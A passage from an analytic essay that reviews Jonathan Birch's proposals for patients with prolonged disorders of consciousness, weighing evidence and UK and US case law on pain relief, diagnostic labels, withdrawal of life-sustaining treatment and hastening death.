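British guidance already comes close to this. The Royal College of Physicians' *Prolonged disorders of consciousness following sudden onset brain injury* (2020) tells clinicians to assume that grimacing, moaning and similar behaviour indicates discomfort, "at least until there is clear evidence to the contrary". Birch suspects this caveat is a compromise with the older view. He thinks it unhelpful, because nobody knows what would count as clear evidence that a patient who grimaces feels nothing. Elsewhere the guidelines omit the caveat and ask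 staff to treat any possible sign of distress as distress, whatever the patient's cognitive capacity.

The caveat is sensible in one case. A doctor may discover that a grimace is part of a seizure or muscle spasm, and should then treat the seizure or spasm. This discovery is evidence about what caused the grimace, not about whether the patient can feel. Proposal 1 already allows for it, since a doctor would not take a seizure as a sign of pain in a conscious patient either. The college could remove the ambiguity by limiting the caveat to evidence of another cause.

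It has not yet done so. The guidelines were due for review in 2025, but in June 2026 the Royal College of Physicians still offered the 2020 edition on its website.

### Is pain relief the safer mistake?

Birch's argument from unequal risks is strongest when the precaution has few drawbacks. A local anaesthetic before a minor procedure, for example, is a small burden if it might prevent agony. The case for stronger drugs is less clear. Hawkins supports generous pain relief but warns that it can conflict with rehabilitation and with keeping the patient alert, so doctors should weigh it carefully and revisit the decision over time. A patient who feels no pain but might regain awareness could lose something important through months of unnecessary sedation. In the book's first chapter, Birch describes the harm of wrongly assuming sentience as the money, time and attention spent on unneeded precautions,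 but here the harm falls on the patient.

Proposal 1 also depends on signs, and a patient in pain may not show any. Birch's book gives an extreme example from another field. In 1985 a premature baby, Jeffrey Lawson, had hours of heart surgery with no anaesthesia or pain relief, under a drug that paralysed him, so he could not have shown any sign of pain. The anaesthesiologist later told his mother that she had never been shown proof that premature babies feel pain. A brain injury may also leave a patient unable to move their face or limbs in response to pain.

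Hawkins therefore goes further than Birch. She wants doctors to strongly consider pain relief for all patients with disorders of consciousness, even those who show no visible signs and test negative for CMD.

How far to follow her depends on two separate probabilities: that the patient can feel pain at all, and that something is hurting the patient now. Suppose a doctor puts the chance that a man can feel pain at 20 per cent. If he needs a procedure that would hurt almost anyone, the chance that it will hurt him is also close to 20 per cent, whether or not he grimaces. When he has no wound, infection or sign of discomfort, the chance that he is in pain might be 1 per cent. A drug that leaves him too drowsy for physiotherapy does the same harm in both cases, but is much easier to justify for the procedure.

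Birch does not think proportionality reduces to a cost-benefit calculation, and nobody can measure the 20 per cent. But the example suggests a useful addition to Proposal 1, that staff should give pain relief before any procedure that would normally hurt, without waiting for a reaction. That would have helped Kate Bainbridge, who found suction through the mouth painful. At other times, doctors could look for likely causes of pain and try a cautious dose of pain relief, which is more defensible than constant sedation or doing nothing.

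Doctors have changed their practice under similar uncertainty before. In the 1980s, K. J. S. Anand led a randomised trial comparing light and deep anaesthesia for newborns in surgery, and found a massive stress response in those who had only light anaesthesia. Anand acknowledged that this did not prove they felt pain, but in 1987 two American medical societies recommended anaesthesia and pain relief for newborns. The stress response was itself dangerous, so even a doctor who doubted that newborns could feel had a medical reason to prevent it. With brain-injured adults, there can be a medical reason to avoid strong drugs, because they may slow rehabilitation. The precedent supports acting before there is proof, but it does not show that the drugs will be as clearly worthwhile for these adults.

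### Extending the presumption beyond pain

Proposal 2 applies the same caution to every important clinical decision. Staff should not assume that the patient is incapable of experience, and should consider the patient's best interests as fully as they can, including well-being as well as the avoidance of suffering. Birch adds that treating a patient as able to feel has no implications for prognosis. A family told that staff are treating their son this way should not conclude that he is expected to recover, since a person might be able to feel pain for decades without ever regaining the ability to communicate.

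The book contains two versions of this proposal. The opening summary applies it to a patient with "a prolonged disorder of consciousness", and chapter 9 to a patient "who is displaying sleep-wake cycles". The difference matters in the first weeks, because British clinicians call a disorder of consciousness "prolonged" only when it has lasted more than four weeks, according to NR Times' *Two journeys, one team*. A woman who begins to open her eyes ten days after a cardiac arrest would therefore be covered by the chapter's wording but not the summary's.

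The wording in chapter 9 is better, because reaching the fourth week doesn't make a patient more likely to feel. It also fits Birch's proposal elsewhere in the book to treat lab-grown brain tissue as a sentience candidate if it has a working brainstem that produces sleep-wake cycles. Neither version covers patients in a coma, who have no such cycles, but Proposal 1 does.

Under Proposal 2, carers would pay attention to whether patients are comfortable, frightened or lonely. Graham suggests music, television and company for patients with CMD, and Hawkins recommends similar comforts for all patients. She cites studies in which familiar voices or stories from the patient's life increased activity in the cortex and, in some cases, were followed by better recovery. These measures cost little and do not make patients drowsy, so the argument from unequal risks is stronger for them than for sedatives.

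Hawkins also believes that every patient with a disorder of consciousness may be capable of existential distress, such as anguish over a life without freedom or purpose. She reasons that they may still feel fear or anxiety, and that some may have thoughts that no test can detect. Existential distress is plausible in a patient with CMD who understands what has happened, but much less so in someone with only the raw feelings that Panksepp describes, because despair about the future requires some idea of the future. Patients can feel fear and loneliness without that idea, and those feelings are reason enough to offer company and reassurance.

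The philosopher Matthew Braddock defends a broader presumption, which he calls "precautionary personhood". As Hawkins summarises it, carers who are uncertain whether a patient is conscious should assume that the patient is, because denying personhood to a conscious patient is morally worse than granting it to an unconscious one. Birch is inclined to agree but confines his own argument to sentience.

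That restraint makes his case easier to accept. Philosophers disagree about what makes someone a person, and many think it takes more than the ability to feel. Graham points out that the duty to relieve pain does not depend on the answer, because suffering is bad for whoever feels it. A doctor who rejects Braddock's presumption would still have the same reason to treat a patient's pain.

### What would be lost without the labels?

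Proposal 3 would phase out the diagnoses of PVS, MCS minus and MCS plus in treatment and in law. Clinicians would instead use the broader term PDOC, with a profile of each patient's abilities and needs. Birch says he began his research expecting to improve the line between PVS and MCS, but came to doubt that there should be one. Calling one group "minimally conscious" implies that the other is not conscious at all. Replacing "vegetative state" with "unresponsive wakefulness syndrome" removes an insulting word but keeps that implication.

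Much of British practice could stay the same. Clinicians still have to make a formal diagnosis, but Birch found that the detailed annexes on managing patients' practical problems do not use the three labels. A physiotherapist who knows that a patient reaches for objects with the left hand and tires after ten minutes learns little more from the label "MCS minus".

The labels are more useful for prognosis. The 1994 task force, for example, considered a vegetative state permanent after a year if the cause was a head injury, and after three months if it was a lack of oxygen. Such rules depend on separating patients who show signs of awareness from those who do not. Researchers also need common categories to compare patients between hospitals. Birch does not rule out using the labels to predict recovery, though he expects more precise categories to replace them eventually.

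This exception may be hard to contain. Doctors use a prognosis to decide how much rehabilitation to offer, and families use it to decide about treatment. If "vegetative" remains in the prognosis, doctors and families will still use it in the discussions from which Birch wants to remove it, and relatives will probably still take it to mean that the patient feels nothing.

Clinicians could drop the diagnostic label and keep the predictive information. They might record that a patient has shown no repeatable response to commands in five examinations and does not follow a moving mirror. This describes the same behaviour as the old label but, unlike it, makes no claim about what the patient feels. Researchers could still use the description to sort patients and estimate their chances of recovery. Clinicians could also still see changes from month to month, which matters because a new response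 may be a reason to increase rehabilitation.

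## How should decisions about ending life-sustaining treatment be made?

A patient who cannot breathe without a ventilator dies soon after doctors switch it off. But many patients with severe brain injuries begin to breathe on their own, and then need only nursing care and clinically assisted nutrition and hydration (CANH), which is food and water given by tube or drip. Doctors and relatives may later agree that the patient would not have wanted to live like this. In Britain and many other countries, the only lawful way to let the patient die is to stop treatment, which usually means stopping CANH. The Royal College of Physicians estimates that death then takes two to three weeks, as dehydration causes the kidneys, heart and other organs to fail.

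### The window of opportunity

Kitzinger and Kitzinger, in *The 'window of opportunity' for death after severe brain injury*, use "window of opportunity" to mean the early period when stopping treatment brings a quick death. It lasts a few months at most, until the patient no longer needs surgery, a ventilator or a tracheostomy. The researchers, whose own sister has a severe brain injury, interviewed 34 relatives of patients and analysed the interviews with the 26, from 14 families, who believed that the patient would rather be dead. They recruited people through support groups, websites and their own contacts, so the interviews cannot show how common this belief is. They do show how families come to miss the window.

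Four of the 14 families told doctors within a week of the injury that the patient might not want life-sustaining treatment, but the treatment continued. The other ten accepted it at first, and many wanted to give the patient a chance without realising that the choice would not be available later. One couple arrived at the hospital expecting doctors to switch off their teenage son's ventilator, but a different, more hopeful consultant proposed a tracheostomy. They agreed, too shocked to take in his warning that there would be "no way back". More than nine years later their son was in a permanent vegetative state.

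If a patient develops pneumonia, doctors have another chance to let the patient die by withholding antibiotics, but this is often no kinder. One woman believed that her husband would rather be dead, but asked for antibiotics when she saw him choking on phlegm. Birch mentions a patient's relative who had a decision to stop CANH reversed and watched the patient die of gangrene two years later.

Many relatives find the idea of stopping CANH unbearable. One told the Kitzingers, in an interview Birch quotes, that "to starve somebody to death seems a particularly cruel thing to do." Several of the relatives he quotes were imagining such a death, and some who have watched one describe it differently. One of these called it a "very calming, peaceful experience" and thought the staff had got the drugs right. But even when the patient seems calm, relatives watch the body deteriorate for days or weeks.

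The Royal College of Physicians advises doctors to aim for a "calm coma", increasing painkillers and sedatives until the patient shows no distress. It reports that most patients die peacefully, but a minority sweat, groan and grimace dramatically as their body chemistry changes. Sedatives may fail even at exceptionally high doses because many act on the cortex, which is already badly damaged. The college also suggests telling relatives that a vegetative patient has no awareness, so far as anyone can tell, and therefore "will not suffer in any way". Doctors should not offer that reassurance, since the college accepts in the same guidelines that nobody can be certain these patients feel nothing. They could honestly say instead that they will treat every sign of distress.

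### Deciding before the prognosis is clear

Doctors know least about a patient's chances of recovery while the window for ending life-sustaining treatment is open. If they predict a bad outcome and stop treatment, the patient dies, and nobody can discover whether the prediction was wrong. The bioethicist Syd Johnson calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy. The death may also enter the data used for later predictions, making the signs that doctors relied on look more reliable than they are.

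Birch's main evidence that this is common is a 2011 Canadian study led by Alexis Turgeon. *Factors associated with withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy in severe traumatic brain injury* (Côte, Turgeon and colleagues, 2011) describes the group as 720 patients on ventilators at six centres, of whom 228 died. Turgeon found that 160 of the deaths (70.2 per cent) followed the withdrawal of treatment, about half of them within three days of the injury.

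British hospitals have moved in the same direction. Chapalain, Huet and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital mortality, withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy decisions and early secondary brain insults*, studied 45,684 intensive care patients with head injuries in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Between 2009 and 2024, the share whose doctors decided to withdraw treatment rose from 7.5 to 19.7 per cent, with just over half of these decisions made in the first three days. Patients were older by the end, but the rise remained after the researchers adjusted for age and other measured differences.

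These figures do not show how many of the patients would have recovered. To estimate that, Sanders (2024), in *Recovery Potential in Patients Who Died After Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment*, used data from TRACK-TBI, an American study of head injuries, to match 80 patients who had died after withdrawal with similar patients whose treatment had continued. Of the 56 matched patients whom researchers followed to six months, 31 had died anyway. More than 30 per cent of the survivors, or at least eight people, had regained at least partial independence, meaning, on the scale used, that they could manage alone for at least eight hours a day. They made up about one in seven of the 56.

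Matching can account only for differences researchers have recorded. Healy, Edlow and Bodien, in *Accounting for Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment in the Analysis of Traumatic Brain*, warn that no method of analysis is unbiased if unrecorded traits influenced the decision to withdraw treatment. If doctors stopped treatment partly because of something missing from the data, the matched patients who stayed on treatment may have had better chances from the start.

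Recovery can also take much longer than six months. UPMC's *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026) describes a study in which more than a third of patients who were fully dependent at three months had become at least partly independent by two years. This figure excludes patients who died in the first three months, so it is not an estimate for all patients on a ventilator. Shawn Eagle, who led the study, notes that patients who recover well often do not follow commands until nearly two weeks after the injury.

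The evidence is weaker for patients who have had a cardiac arrest. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations*, 38 experts reviewed 1,431 patients who had died after withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment, and judged that 913 (63.8 per cent) had had a chance of recovery. That chance may have been small, and nobody can check the experts' opinions against what would have happened if treatment had continued.

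Some patients who die after early withdrawal would therefore probably have regained a degree of independence, though many others would have died anyway or survived with severe disabilities. Whether a one in seven chance justifies weeks of intensive care may depend on what the patient would have wanted.

### Sentience can count on either side

The philosophers Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu argued in *Brain Damage and the Moral Significance of Consciousness* (2009) that consciousness can give stronger reasons to let a patient die, because only a conscious patient can suffer from the condition. These reasons may be stronger still, they argued, if the patient retains a good deal of mental ability. Their argument challenges the idea that doctors should keep a patient alive if the patient might be conscious. Wilkinson, Kahane and colleagues applied it to brain scans in *Functional neuroimaging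 and withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment from vegetative patients* (2009), and concluded that discovering consciousness may provide more reason to withdraw treatment.

Some families have reached the same view from experience. A woman who had fought for her brother's rehabilitation told Kitzinger and Kitzinger that he was very aware of his situation, and that it "isn't one you'd want to be aware of". But a patient who can feel may also enjoy music, warmth or the presence of a relative. Sentience gives the patient a stake in how their life goes from now on. Carers still have to ask whether that life is likely to contain more comfort or distress, whether it may improve, and what the patient would have thought of it.

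This is consistent with Birch's Proposal 4, in which he asks doctors to base decisions about withdrawing treatment on a comprehensive assessment of the patient's best interests, not on whether the diagnosis is PVS or MCS. His general presumption that patients may be sentient does not commit him to prolonging their lives, because it requires carers to consider a patient's well-being but does not settle whether continued treatment would serve it.

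### How much the diagnosis matters in law

English law once relied heavily on the distinction that Birch rejects. In 1993 the courts first approved withdrawing feeding from a vegetative patient, Tony Bland, whose brain was injured in the Hillsborough stadium disaster. When Kitzinger and Kitzinger wrote in 2012, every such withdrawal still needed a court application. Approval was almost automatic once an independent expert confirmed a permanent vegetative state, but a judge had refused the only application brought by a family for a patient in MCS. The courts were therefore more willing to end the lives of the patients who seemed least likely to be suffering.

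In *An NHS Trust v Y* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that doctors need no court order to withdraw CANH if they follow the Mental Capacity Act and the relevant guidance, and agree with the family about the patient's best interests. According to Compassion in Dying's *Supreme Court confirms judicial approval not needed for withdrawal of life-prolonging treatment*, this applies to patients in MCS as well as PVS. When the parties disagree or the decision is finely balanced, cases still go to the Court of Protection, which decides for people who lack mental capacity.

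In 2025 the Court of Protection considered YD, a 60-year-old man in a vegetative state after a brain haemorrhage. Kitzinger (2025), in *Commentary on Re YD (Refusal of Withdrawal of Treatment) [2025] EWCOP 31* reports that his consultant and an independent expert both thought continued treatment was against his best interests, while his family and friends wanted it to continue. In *The Hillingdon Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v YD & Others*, the judge, Theis, described his long-held beliefs about natural remedies and the spiritual world. PILA's *Court of Protection of England & Wales Refuses Withdrawal of Life Support* (2025) reports that she refused to let the hospital stop clinically assisted nutrition and hydration (CANH), although the medical consensus was that he had no realistic prospect of regaining awareness. A legal commentary in Inner Temple Library's *There are more things in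 heaven and earth that are dreamt of* (2025) attributes such outcomes to the weight the law gives a person's own wishes, beliefs and values.

A year later the court reached the opposite result for FHR, a 28-year-old man who had been in a PDOC since January 2020. Solicitor News' *Court Rules Treatment Should Stop for Man in Prolonged Disorder of Consciousness* reports that the court ruled in August 2026 that CANH was no longer in his best interests. In *Mid Yorkshire Teaching NHS Trust v QM & Anor*, also from 2026, everyone accepted that the patient was at the lowest end of awareness, but the judge still treated her best interests as the central issue. English law already does most of what Proposal 4 recommends on this point.

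Many patients wait years before anyone asks what is in their best interests. In *NHS Kent & Medway Integrated Care Board v OQD & Anor* (2026), Lieven considered an application to stop clinically assisted nutrition and hydration for a man who had been in essentially the same state for 12 years. Kitzinger and Kitzinger describe another patient whom carers kept alive in a vegetative state for 23 years, with no evidence that he would have wanted it. Regular reviews would probably help such patients more than any change to the diagnostic labels.

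Solicitors Journal's *Townsend v Epsom and St Helier* describes a 2026 case in which a hospital treated stopping a brain-injured man's dialysis as a purely clinical decision. The Court of Appeal held that such decisions always require an assessment of best interests. It remains unsettled who must bring a dispute to court. Evangelicals Now's *Court questions* (2026) reported in August that the Supreme Court would rule on whether the NHS bodies that commission care must themselves take such disputes to the Court of Protection.

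American courts generally give more weight to what the patient would have chosen, and the rules differ between states. In California the distinction between PVS and MCS still matters. Robert Wendland was minimally conscious after a road accident, and his wife wanted to stop his tube feeding. In 2001 the state's Supreme Court ruled that a conservator (a court-appointed guardian) needed clear and convincing evidence of the patient's wishes or best interests to do this to a conscious patient who was not terminally ill. This standard did not apply to patients in a coma or PVS. Proposal 4 would therefore change more in California than in England.

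### Would a faster death let families wait?

Birch's other two proposals concern how and when patients die. In Proposal 5, he calls for more humane ways to hasten death than withdrawing CANH. At minimum, he wants clinicians to face no risk of punishment for giving large doses of sedatives or painkillers after a decision to withdraw CANH. Proposal 6 is that if a humane method becomes available, doctors should normally delay decisions about withdrawal until the patient's condition has stabilised.

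Proposal 6 depends on Proposal 5 because families would have less reason to hurry if a quick death remained possible later. Kitzinger and Kitzinger's interviews with relatives support this. Several of the relatives had since written instructions refusing treatment for themselves immediately after a brain injury. One accepted that she might die too soon, but preferred that to the risk of ending up like her husband. She might have accepted a few weeks of treatment if she could have relied on a quick death being possible later.

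The minimum version of Proposal 5 would not give her that assurance. If doctors used their protection only to relieve distress, the patient would be more comfortable but might still take two or three weeks to die, and a family that dreaded those weeks would still have a reason to act early. Death would be quick if a doctor used the protection to give a fatal dose, but protection from punishment does not oblige any doctor to do this, so a family deciding on the third day could not count on it.

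Even Birch's minimum proposal would, in effect, permit euthanasia for one group of patients. It would protect specialists "regardless of the dose used and the outcome for the patient", which would cover a dose given in order to kill. The Royal College of Physicians confirms that doctors often increase sedation too slowly because they fear accusations of deliberate overdosing, but it adds that the law already treats doses given to control symptoms as coincidental to the death. Clearer legal guidance might therefore be enough to remove that fear. France has a more limited model. According to Kitzinger and Kitzinger, doctors there must use sedation or painkillers to eliminate any suffering that withdrawing treatment might cause. This protects patients from distress without allowing doctors to kill them, but it does not keep the window of opportunity open.

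Doctors could still adopt part of Proposal 6 now. Many withdrawals happen within three days, while Eagle's patients who recovered well often took nearly two weeks to follow a command. When a patient still needs a ventilator and the prognosis is unclear, waiting another week or two may provide useful information without removing the option of withdrawing ventilation. The main risk is that the patient starts to breathe unaided, which would remove that option.

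Waiting could also burden patients, families and clinicians unnecessarily, as van Veen, van der Jagt and colleagues (2021) point out in *Occurrence and timing of withdrawal of life-sustaining measures in traumatic brain injury*. If the patient can feel, the weeks of waiting may include pain and fear, and heavy sedation would make signs of recovery harder to see. So the default should not apply when a patient is already dying or has clearly refused life-sustaining treatment in advance.

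### Objections to hastening death

Many doctors accept the doctrine of double effect. It allows them to give a drug that may shorten life if they intend only to relieve suffering and the risk is proportionate, but forbids them to relieve suffering by killing the patient. Birch does not address the doctrine when he discusses these proposals. A defender of Proposal 5 could reply that withdrawing CANH from a stable patient also aims at death. Lord Browne-Wilkinson, a judge in the Bland case, acknowledged that the whole purpose of stopping the feeding was to bring about Bland's death.

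Opponents can answer that a doctor who stops CANH is ending an intervention that no longer serves the patient, whereas a lethal injection is a new act that needs its own justification. This explains why the law treats the two differently, but it does not show that dying over two or three weeks is better for the patient than dying in a few minutes.

Some people object to withdrawing CANH at all. The Catholic Herald reports that the Anscombe Centre, a bioethics institute in Oxford, condemned the 2018 ruling for making it easier to deprive patients of food and water. The centre cited Catholic teaching that carers should provide CANH while it remains effective and imposes no great burden, and added that it does not burden an unconscious patient. Birch's uncertainty about sentience weakens that last claim, because a patient who might be conscious might also find the treatment a burden.

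Disability-rights advocates worry that people without disabilities decide that a disabled life is not worth living. Kitzinger and Kitzinger cite a European survey in which 82 per cent of medical and paramedical professionals said they would not want to be kept alive in a permanent vegetative state, and 70 per cent in a minimally conscious one. Such answers may be a poor guide to how life feels to the patient. In 2011 Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues surveyed people with locked-in syndrome, who are fully conscious but almost completely paralysed, and 47 of the 65 who gave usable answers rated themselves happy. Those people could communicate, and the unhappiest may not have replied, so the result does not apply directly to patients with PDOC. But it is a good reason to distrust a doctor's or relative's horror at the patient's condition. Birch accepts that some patients may have positive well-being,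 but he does not explain how a best-interests assessment would guard against underestimating it.

Birch's proposal also raises a problem of consent, because it would let other people choose a faster death for someone who cannot ask for it. Campaigns for assisted dying usually rest on a person's own request. The bill that the House of Commons passed in June 2025, for example, covered only terminally ill adults with the mental capacity to make the decision, so it would not have applied to these patients. Birch would limit his proposal to cases in which relatives and clinicians all agree that a faster death is in the patient's best interests. Their agreement is a useful safeguard, but they may all be wrong about what the patient wanted. Withdrawing CANH carries the same risk, and these patients do not consent to continued treatment either. However, a rapid method leaves less time for anyone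 to change their mind, which is a reason to require stronger evidence of the patient's values before using it.

The only objection Birch answers directly is that his proposal would start a slippery slope. He argues that a practice is not wrong just because a bad one might develop from it, if people can take precautions against that. He would restrict the new rules to patients with a confirmed PDOC and have reliable figures published on how many die this way, leaving other diagnoses for separate debate.

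That answers the claim that a slide is inevitable, but the limit he proposes looks hard to defend. If stopping CANH is too cruel for a patient with a brain injury, it is presumably too cruel for someone with advanced dementia whose family and doctors have made the same decision. English practice has also widened before, from stopping CANH for vegetative patients with a judge's approval to stopping it for minimally conscious patients without one. Supporters of the 2018 ruling see that change as an improvement, while opponents see it as an example of the slippery slope. Published figures would help people notice a further change, but not judge whether it was a mistake.
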